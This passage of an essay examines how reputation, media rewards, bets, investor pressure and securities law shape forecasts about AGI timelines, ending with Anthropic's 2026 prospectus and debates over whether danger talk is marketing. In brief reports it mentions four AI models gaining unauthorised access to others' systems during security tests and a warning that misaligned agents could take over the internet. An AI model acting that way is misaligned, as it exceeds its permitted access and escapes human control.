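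A sophisticated audience would notice forecasters shading their predictions towards the consensus, so the shading would stop working. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become vaguer instead of biased. In their simplest example, the forecaster says only "high" or "low", which for AI would be something like "sooner than most people think". They also find an exception for forecasters who know their own ability. Well-informed people tend to hold views further from the consensus, so forecasters who are sure of their talent may exaggerate to show it.

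Both distortions depend on a shared expectation, because without one there is no cluster of forecasts to join or avoid. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment on reputation by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. Expert dates for AGI differ by decades, so both effects may be weaker than they are in forecasts of next year's economic growth. But a small circle can still have its own narrow consensus. Researchers can protect their standing by predicting a date close to the one their colleagues expect, whether that is 2029 or 2070. The wish to fit in can therefore produce early or late dates, depending on whose opinion the forecaster cares about.

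### Checking forecasts after something dramatic

Audiences often check forecasts only after a disaster or a surprise. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, newspapers celebrated economists who had warned of it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) argues that this habit makes it worthwhile to always predict calamity.

Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show that judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes can make the worse one look better. They generated 10,000 outcomes that varied around zero and gave two forecasters the same information about each. One reported the best available estimate, and the other, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to it. Over all the outcomes, the average squared error was 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the first forecaster and 1.61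 for the extremist.

The problem also arises outside the news. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether it had forecast the rush. Even a well-calibrated forecast will look too low on such days.

Experts can also be punished for failing to warn. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, a court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for manslaughter. The scientists won their appeal, but the case gave experts a strong reason to overstate danger. A researcher who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic may feel a milder version of this pressure, since people would forgive a false alarm more easily than a failure to warn.

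Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring probabilities over every case, with a proper scoring rule that gives extra weight to the extreme part of the range. Evaluators can also safely group cases by the forecast, as a calibration check does, but not by the outcome.

The dilemma applies to AI mainly where forecasts have no deadline. When a new system startles people, they look for those who predicted it, which they don't do when little is happening. Someone who has said "very soon" for ten years will be among those they find. If a forecast names a year, people have a reason to check it when that year ends, and some missed AI dates are still famous decades later.

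### One big success

A person who correctly predicts a rare event may be a worse forecaster than people who didn't predict it. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) derives this from a formal model and reports supporting evidence from two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

Suppose interest rates jump unexpectedly in 5 quarters out of 100. A careful forecaster predicts a jump in 2 quarters and is right once. A rash forecaster predicts a jump in 30 quarters and is right three times. Counting both false alarms and missed jumps, the careful forecaster makes 5 mistakes and the rash one makes 29. But people pay attention when a jump occurs, and the rash forecaster is three times as likely to have predicted it.

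Denrell's (2013) *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* reports that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, while those whose contrarian calls paid off once or twice got a reputation as sages. The survey data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Christina Fang extends the warning to people who foresee a disruptive technology and says that forecasting awards could end up going to "a procession of cranks".

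Denrell and Fang's findings may not apply directly to AI, because they studied quantities that usually stay near their recent values, where bold predictions usually fail. AI has progressed quickly for several years, and conventional forecasts usually underestimated its pace over that period. Someone who has been right about AI once may just have been lucky. Being right on many independent questions probably isn't luck, but AI questions are seldom independent. A person who expected rapid progress in general could have been right about mathematics, coding and science tests for that single reason, so ten correct answers may be little more evidence of skill than one or two.

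The recent record also limits how much impatience can explain. Hoga and Lehmann suggest that impatience may partly explain why experts have tended to be too optimistic about new technology. If it had been the main influence on AI forecasts, the predicted dates would have been too early, but most forecasts in Todd's comparison underestimated the pace of progress. Forecasters may still have moved their dates earlier, but not by enough to offset that underestimate.

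These models describe company leaders least well. Ottaviani and Sørensen deliberately leave out "partisan" forecasters, whose rewards depend on what the audience does after hearing the forecast. Founders raising money are partisan in this sense, as are campaigners who want governments to slow AI down. Both can get what they want within months of publishing a date, long before anyone can check the forecast.

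## What audiences reward in commentators, both enthusiasts and sceptics

A founder who publishes an early date usually wants investors or officials to act on it, while a commentator mainly wants people to read, share and subscribe. Readers decide whether to do so years before anyone can tell if a forecast about AI was right, so they have to go by how sure the writer sounds, how striking the story is and how well it fits what they already think. Both enthusiasts and sceptics can make a living by appealing to readers in these ways.

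### Confidence

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the experts most in demand with the media made less accurate forecasts than their obscure colleagues. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered more than 80,000 probability estimates over about 20 years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question was whether something, such as a country's growth rate, would rise, fall or stay about the same. As a group, the experts did little or no better than someone who gives every outcome the same chance. Tetlock attributed the differences in accuracy between experts to their styles of thinking. Some explained events through one big idea, which made for simple stories and good interviews, while the more accurate ones drew on many ideas and hedged.

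Hedging has not worked well in AI forecasting, which is a reason not to discount every confident voice. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one, and they proved too slow. People with the single idea that more computing power would keep improving the models did better. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews gives the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on scaling projected $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment for 2026, when the actual figure was heading for $650–700 billion.

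In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore showed how competition for an audience can produce overconfidence. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they could buy advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how sure each adviser was but not the advice itself. The surer advisers sold more, and the advisers as a group became surer over the rounds. Buyers learned to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but confidence had a stronger effect on their choices. When a buyer could only take or leave a single adviser, the rise in confidence disappeared.

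Confident people can lose their advantage in credibility when their claims are checked. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had people judge witnesses in a mock trial. Participants found the confident witness more credible until they learned that the witness had got a detail wrong, after which they preferred one who had been unsure about that detail. A commentator who says AGI is certain by 2035, or certain never to come, can benefit from sounding confident for a long time before any such correction.

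### Surprise, anger and agreement

*The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) tracked about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that false ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. The false stories were also more novel, which the paper suggests was part of the reason. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) examined nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles and found that those that provoked awe or anger were more likely to reach the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad ones were less likely to. Claims that machines will soon outthink everyone can provoke awe, and claims that the whole industry is a swindle can provoke anger, but a report that progress continued at roughly last year's rate is unlikely to provoke either.

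Readers also like to hear that they were right. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer built a model of this in *The Market for News* (2005). Suppose the evidence a newspaper holds points to the value *d*, its readers already believe *b*, and the paper reports *d* + *s*, where *s* is slant. Readers dislike slant, at a cost of *c* × *s*², and dislike contradiction, at a cost of *a* × (*d* + *s* − *b*)². The slant that displeases them least is

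*s* = (*b* − *d*) × *a* / (*a* + *c*)

The newspaper therefore moves its report part of the way from the evidence to its readers' belief. If the evidence points to AGI in 2034 and readers dislike slant and being contradicted equally, a newspaper whose readers expect 2050 will print 2042, and one whose readers expect 2028 will print 2031, even if neither editor has any view about AI.

In this model, competition doesn't remove the slant. If all readers believe the same thing, rival newspapers cut their prices but slant just as much. If readers' AI timelines are spread evenly from 2030 to 2050, two competing newspapers move apart to avoid a price war. One writes as if its readers expect 2025 and the other as if they expect 2055, though no reader holds either view. This second result probably applies poorly to newsletters, since many are free. A person who reads both newspapers can offset the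 slant and work out roughly what the evidence was.

Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the American left has persuaded itself that AI is something to hate, mock and ignore. A writer on the left who took the technology seriously would therefore be contradicting their readers. Kagan-Kans's own article appeared in Transformer, an AI policy publication whose readers presumably needed little persuading that the left should pay attention.

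In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May likewise suspects motivated reasoning among writers and artists who attack AI, but adds that they are experts on the institutions they say AI is damaging, so their arguments need answering.

### Near dates and standing warnings

Audiences reward enthusiasts most for dramatic claims with near dates. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. That forecast failed, but his predictions still drew attention. His post of 31 August 2026 promising superhuman AI at every digital task by the end of 2027 had more than 1.5 million views within days. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) complains that most reporters just pass such forecasts on, and that The Information, a technology news site, repeated a batch of them without looking at Musk's record. He names a few exceptions,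 including the editor of *The Economist*, who challenged Musk in an interview.

Sceptics' claims last longer, because "this is hype" and "this is a bubble" seldom come with a date. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* reports that Ed Zitron, a technology columnist, first called AI a bubble in March 2024 and that his newsletter has 80,000 subscribers. A crash in 2025, 2027 or 2031 would seem to support his claim equally well. Longreads (2025) attributes his appeal partly to the promise that the industry will get what it deserves, and notes that he is also a publicist for mostly technology clients, some of them in AI.

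Ed Zitron has done badly when he has made specific predictions. The programmer Dan Luu checked his record in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, which starts with a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Zitron cited a fall in Facebook's users, a figure that seems to have come from an outside tracking firm. Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu thinks people share Zitron's work because he is angry and because it lets them say that someone has gone through the numbers. Luu had earlier checked well-known futurists from Wikipedia's list and found that their predictions and reasoning were generally wrong too. Unlike Tetlock, he did not compare Zitron or the futurists with obscure forecasters, so his audits show that famous commentators can have poor records, but not that they tend to do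 worse than obscure ones.

Sceptics can also maintain a warning by changing its subject. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes a "shell game" in which the sceptic says that nobody ever doubted AI could do whatever it has just done, and promises to reconsider when it does the next thing. Some claims need no such adjustment. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing device since a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, and still covers unrelated technologies. That may well be true, but no AI achievement could count against it, because it is a claim about a word.

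The press rewards commentary that fits the current mood. In August 2025, after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, Fortune (2025) listed the warning signs of an AI crash. A year later, Scientific American published *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026), with a second title online about an "AI apocalypse".

### Marcus on Musk and Marcus on Schmidt

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is so well known for doubting AI that his name has become a verb. When Apple researchers published evidence in 2025 that reasoning models fail on some puzzles, an investor wrote that Apple had "GaryMarcus'd" them. Marcus took this as a compliment in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*. An audience that uses his name this way expects him to be sceptical about AI.

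Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus said at once that he didn't believe it and offered to bet against it, and he was right.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a forecast about AI in mathematics that Marcus called "pure fantasy". By Todd's account, Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress of 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

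Many others also doubted Schmidt's forecast. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. As late as 28 August 2026, Schneier and Rafi (2026) wrote in The Guardian, in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, that AI models were "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians. But a 7% chance allows for the possibility that Schmidt was right, while "fantasy" does not. The two forecasts Marcus rejected were also very different. Musk's required AI to overtake people in all areas, while Schmidt's concerned one subject, where a computer can often check the answer and models can therefore practise extensively. A commentator known for scepticism has little reason to look for that difference, since most bold forecasts fail and each failure pleases the audience.

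Marcus has a better record of predicting harm. By his own tally, his December 2022 warnings of mass-produced misinformation and of deaths linked to chatbots have both come true. Someone who is sceptical of AI's capabilities may still be good at predicting the harm it will do.

### What a bet reveals

Marcus has tried harder than most commentators to make wrong forecasts cost money. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029. In 2024 Marcus offered $1 million against Musk's forecast for 2025, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise it to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Under the post, another reader offered $50 million, "VC cash only". Marcus offered $1 million again in 2026. Musk did not respond to either of the million-dollar offers.

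Musk's silence about Marcus's offers to bet is weak evidence that Musk doubts his own predictions, because $1 million is very little to someone with his fortune. The offers are better evidence that Marcus believed his, since he could have lost the money if Musk had accepted. They also gave Marcus something to write about whether or not anyone accepted. Marcus would have won the 2025 bet, but the 2029 one would still be open, and it looks much riskier for him now than it did in 2022.

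When somebody accepts a bet, the odds show the probability at which it is fair. If one side stakes *x* that an event will happen and the other stakes *y* that it won't, that probability is *x*/(*x* + *y*).

| Event | Staked on it happening | Staked against | Fair if the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| US income per person grows 15% in one year by the end of 2033 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |
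| The AI market crashes by the end of 2026 | $5,000 | $25,000 | 17% |

The first row is Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence. Marcus's acceptance shows only that he puts his chance of losing below 91%, so he may still think he will probably lose, and the money goes to charity whoever wins. In September 2026 he estimated that AI had managed approximately none of the ten tasks. One of them is turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Within days AI was doing this for its own Navier–Stokes proof, so zero already looks too low.

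*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) defines its criterion as growth in real GDP per head, measured from the previous peak. The three people on the fast side, among them the philosopher William MacAskill, need only think that explosive growth has a better than one-in-five chance, so taking the bet doesn't mean they expect it. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who put up $200,000 of the $240,000, must be more than 80% sure that it won't happen. But a dollar would be worth less to the fast side if they won, because the world would suddenly be much richer, so they may need to be surer than 20% for the bet to appeal.

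*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* shows how hard it is to set a date by which the bubble story should be judged wrong. The two parties say that many definitions of a crash run into confounding factors, and they settled on three criteria, two of which had to be met. With AI companies' revenue growing fast, the side betting against a crash asked for payment before the year was out.

Someone who bets on human extinction also can't collect if they win. Greg Colbourn's opponent solved this by paying up front, with Colbourn to pay him back if people are still around after 2027. That works like a loan, which someone might want for ordinary reasons, and a commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR* thought Colbourn could have got better terms elsewhere. Colbourn said the signal mattered to him as well.

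### The middle position

Some commentators expect AI to be powerful and its effects to be slow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the title sounds more dismissive than the argument is. In November 2026 the two founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart commentators by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. They place many company leaders, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, among those who take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles. They say defenders of existing professions and institutions take the obstacles seriously but neglect the potential. They place themselves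 in the quadrant that takes both seriously, which they call sparsely populated.

Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as an example. An enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic about the trials, then ask whether testing could be made faster, a question with no predicted date and nobody to be angry with.

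There is little evidence of how audiences receive this position. Prospect called the 2025 essay important but "much less hyped" than the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author. On Substack, the November announcement showed 71 likes and Marcus's post about Musk showed 222, though Marcus may have more subscribers. Some readers reject any middle position. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call the middle position "untenable", although they mean a compromise over using AI, not over forecasts.

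Readers can also like moderate views for how they feel. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. A forecast of slow change requires little of them, and "bottlenecks will slow it down", like "it's a bubble", sets no date by which it can be proved wrong. Kapoor and colleagues have at least made one part of their view easy to test. They say AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote, and they plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

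## What founders and laboratories gain or risk by the claims they make

Making AGI sound closer than it is may win a commentator some subscribers, but it can be worth billions of dollars to the head of an AI laboratory, whose audience includes investors, business customers, job-seeking engineers and officials writing export rules. Those people can also hold the claim against the company later.

### What a bold claim brings in

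A young company has little revenue to show investors, so it has to persuade them with an account of its future. Martens, Jennings and Jennings (2007), in *Do the Stories They Tell Get Them the Money They Need?*, studied the share-offering documents of high-technology firms. The stories that helped firms raise money gave the firm a clear identity and explained how its plan would reduce the risks. The label "AI" seems to help too. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures estimated that start-ups with the label raised 15–50% more than other software firms. It also looked at 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the product in about 40% of them. Outside databases had applied many of the labels, so the founders had not necessarily lied, but few had a reason to correct them.

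Investors will pay more for a laboratory if they expect AGI sooner. Suppose an investor gives a laboratory a 10% chance of being worth $1 trillion when AGI arrives, expects it to be worth nothing otherwise, and wants a return of 15% a year. If AGI is ten years away, the investor should pay up to $25 billion for the laboratory. If AGI is three years away, the investor should pay up to $66 billion for the same laboratory.

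Customers respond to claims about what AI can do, and perhaps also to warnings about it. In Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, an industry analyst calls Anthropic's essays on self-improving AI "marketing gold" because they keep buyers believing that the technology will accelerate. Ortutay (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. A warning about AI in general can therefore encourage customers to choose Anthropic.

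Recruits care about the mission. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research chief, told its other leaders in an email that the organisation would become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 to defend itself against a lawsuit from Elon Musk.

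Predictions that advanced AI will arrive soon also influence governments. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and used this forecast to argue that the United States should enforce its limits on chip exports to China. The early date made the limits urgent. Amodei may have believed everything he wrote, but the limits would also have helped his company by holding back its Chinese competitors.

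### Promises that turn into requirements

Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology, described a cycle in which a promise becomes a requirement once enough people accept it. Engineers treat it as a target, funders expect progress towards it, and competitors plan as if somebody will get there. Moore's law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years, worked this way for decades. Chipmakers kept to the schedule partly because each believed the others would.

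Garud, Schildt and Lant (2014) argue in *Entrepreneurial Storytelling, Future Expectations, and the Paradox of Legitimacy* that the founder of a new company needs a story about the future to be taken seriously, but that people later judge the company by the expectations the story created. When events fall short, the founder has to revise the story without seeming to have deceived anyone. IBM had this trouble after its Watson system won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and the company promoted it as an aid to cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project that was never used to treat a patient, and IBM sold most of the health business in 2022.

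Large AI companies now sign supply contracts based on the demand they expect. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of computing commitments by early November 2026. Some of its agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). A company with commitments this large has a strong reason to keep forecasting fast progress, because a slower forecast would make investors ask how it will pay.

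Promises about restraint are easier to escape. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. The charter does not specify who decides which projects qualify, and OpenAI has gone on competing. Anthropic pledged in 2023 not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards, but later removed the firm commitment. Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, saw no benefit in stopping training.

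Opponents can also use a company's claims against it in court. Musk's first complaint against OpenAI, in February 2024, alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and that OpenAI therefore had no right to license it to Microsoft. Part of his evidence was a paper by Microsoft's own researchers that reported "sparks" of AGI in the model. Musk withdrew that complaint in June 2024 and brought a new case in federal court, but the first complaint shows why a lawyer might advise against putting such a claim in a paper's title.

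### AGI as a contract term

Musk's complaint relied on an unusual condition in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it received licences only to pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI was losing money, so this definition protected Microsoft well. In February 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would rather look for economic growth of 10% a year. Many economists would agree with him, but he was also setting a demanding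 standard for an event that could cost his company a great deal.

OpenAI never used the AGI clause, even though it had a financial reason to. Declaring AGI would have started a fight with its largest investor and main supplier of computing power, and invited ridicule if the public was unimpressed. The clause was probably more useful as a bargaining chip. Press reports in mid-2025 described it as a sticking point when the companies renegotiated. The October 2025 terms gave the final say on any AGI declaration to the independent panel, and six months later the companies dropped the AGI condition.

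### What American law permits

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A company qualifies if it identifies the forecast as forward-looking and adds specific cautions. Even without the cautions, shareholders must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder suit over Tesla's promises about self-driving cars, partly because many of the statements concerned the future.

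This protection doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. Buyers can sue over a materially false statement in the offering document without showing that the company meant to deceive them. Opinions get more latitude, but in a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can still make a company liable if the people stating it don't believe it, or if they leave out facts that would undermine a reader's trust in its basis. "We believe AGI will arrive by 2028" would be risky in a prospectus if the company's own researchers had told the board something different.

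Companies must also avoid promoting their shares before the offering document is public. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent a draft of this document to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It stated that the number of shares and the price were undecided and that the notice was not an offer, citing Rule 135, which allows such notices if they contain almost nothing else (Anthropic, 2026). Google's founders gave an interview to *Playboy* before the company's 2004 listing, and Google ended up adding the whole text to its prospectus. Companies may keep publishing ordinary factual information for customers, but this exemption doesn't cover forecasts by companies that aren't yet listed. Another rule is less strict about statements made over 30 days before filing, as long as they don't mention the offering, so Anthropic's leaders were probably free to write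 about AI in the summer.

US regulators have acted mainly against false claims about what a product already does. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission fined DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", $193,000. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud, alleging that he had raised more than $40 million by describing purchases as automated when contract workers were completing them by hand. None of these cases involved a date for AGI. Founders face much more legal risk for saying "our system does this" when it doesn't than for saying "our system will do this within two years", so people who want to impress investors have a reason to make their boldest claims about the future.

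### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, after its leaders had spent the year issuing forecasts and warnings. In May, co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, three days after the notice about the draft, Clark and Marina Favaro published a post on this process, known as recursive self-improvement. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that Anthropic's Claude models now produced more than 80% of the code the company adopted, and the company urged an industry-wide pause. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is less definite than Clark's forecast, dating the final stage, "Closing the loop", to "20XX?".

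In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He called for companies to slow down and for recursive self-improvement to be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

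Anthropic's offering document (Form S-1) became public on 26 October. It has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, compared with 38 pages on risks in SpaceX's. Mills counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern it acknowledged "within our organization". It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during security tests. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident.

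This is extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's own leaders had been saying. The passages about runaway AI that Ortutay, Nolan and Mills quote give no dates or probabilities. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10–25%, while Huxiu reports his figure as about 25% for a broader outcome, things going very badly. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, found in a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

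Mowshowitz also concluded that "closing the loop" is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it. A few weeks earlier, Amodei had doubted whether anyone should pursue this. Huxiu adds that Tom Brown, another co-founder, used recursive self-improvement as a selling point for the listing. Amodei's essay and the prospectus differ less on slowing down than the essay's title suggests. In the essay, Amodei commits Anthropic to only one step on its own, admitting outside evaluators, and leaves the rest to agreements between companies and governments. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus.

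The law explains some of these differences. Disappointed investors can sue over a dated forecast in a prospectus, so leaving dates out is prudent. A long risk section isn't good evidence of alarm either, because omitting a risk can lead to a lawsuit and adding a page is easy. The State of AI, a little-known site, predicted in September that lawyers would recast talk of extinction as risks of regulation, reputational damage and liability. Anthropic did state the danger to humanity outright, but many of its warnings end with harm to "our business". Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing includes little about risks to everyone else. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this supports Chakravorti's call for a separate public document more than it suggests concealment.

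Anthropic would more likely have played down the danger to look like a normal investment than to limit its liability, since blunter warnings would have protected it better. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had noted that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the public interest against profit.

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares, according to the Associated Press, and the price rose 17% on the first day. The rise could mean buyers liked the warnings, ignored them or cared only about revenue. Shareholders will have limited power to change what Anthropic's leaders say, because the seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board (*Form S-1*, 2026). But the company still needs to raise money for computing, so a falling share price could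 influence it even if shareholders can't outvote the founders.

### Is danger talk marketing?

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published *The AI Timelines Scam* in 2019. It begins with an organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but said it had to keep its reasons secret because revealing them would speed up AGI. A colleague of Taylor's admired this as a lie nobody could disprove. Taylor argued that predicting near dates brings organisations money and influence, so people should discount those predictions. Seven years later, 20 years looks like a cautious estimate. She may still have been right about the incentives, since an organisation can gain from a true claim.

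Critics later made this charge against companies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei on the risks of AI also "reads as a positioning statement". A writer in the Miami Herald linked Anthropic's safety message to its growth, noting that the company had expanded use of its most powerful model a day after filing to go public and had warned about self-improving AI the same week.

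Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three accusations against AI companies: that they talk about danger to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism, or to bring in rules that only a few large companies could meet. He thinks all three are clearly false.

Anthropic's prospectus is a fair test of the claim that danger sells shares, and it mostly supports Alexander. If Anthropic thought fear attracted investors, it would have had reason to use it in the prospectus. Instead, it kept the claims about self-improvement and softened the ones about catastrophe, which better fits the idea that investors pay for the capability and put up with the danger. Amodei's request that governments make rival companies admit outside evaluators too gives Sacks's theory some support. But Anthropic has had little influence in Washington.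 In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Alexander's first argument is that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. People have also risked or given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably losing millions, because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the worry, but weaker evidence about dates, because a researcher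 can think AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and expect it in 2060. A company can also still profit from repeating a worry that other people sincerely hold.

He also points out that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2013 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when he didn't work in the technology industry, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared that an arms race would make companies neglect safety. Amodei held these views for years before he had a company that could gain from them, so he probably isn't inventing them now. But the old statements aren't evidence for newer and more specific ones, such as the forecast of 6 to 12 months.

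Founders can also be sincere about their timelines and still be unrepresentative. Suppose 1,000 people could found an AI laboratory, and 100 of them expect AGI within ten years. If 20% of those 100 start a company, but only 1% of the others do because they see less point in it, there will be 20 founders with short timelines and 9 with longer ones. If investors then back half of the 20 but only one in ten of the 9, more than 90% of funded founders will have short timelines, compared with 10% of the original group. This can happen without anyone lying or changing their mind.

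Outsiders can learn very little from such a group's agreement, because the process would produce it whether AGI was near or far away. This is a reason to give the founders' dates little extra weight, but not to assume the opposite, since company leaders did best in Todd's comparison.

Alexander's last argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Frightening the public does invite regulation, and the analyst at Constellation Research thinks AI companies have already backed away from talk of replacing workers because people were so angry. But a claim that hurts a company overall can still help it with one audience. Talk of danger may attract researchers who care about safety and reassure a bank choosing between suppliers, while alienating the White House. Executives also misjudge how their claims will be received, so even if a plan is foolish, that is only moderate evidence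 that nobody tried it.

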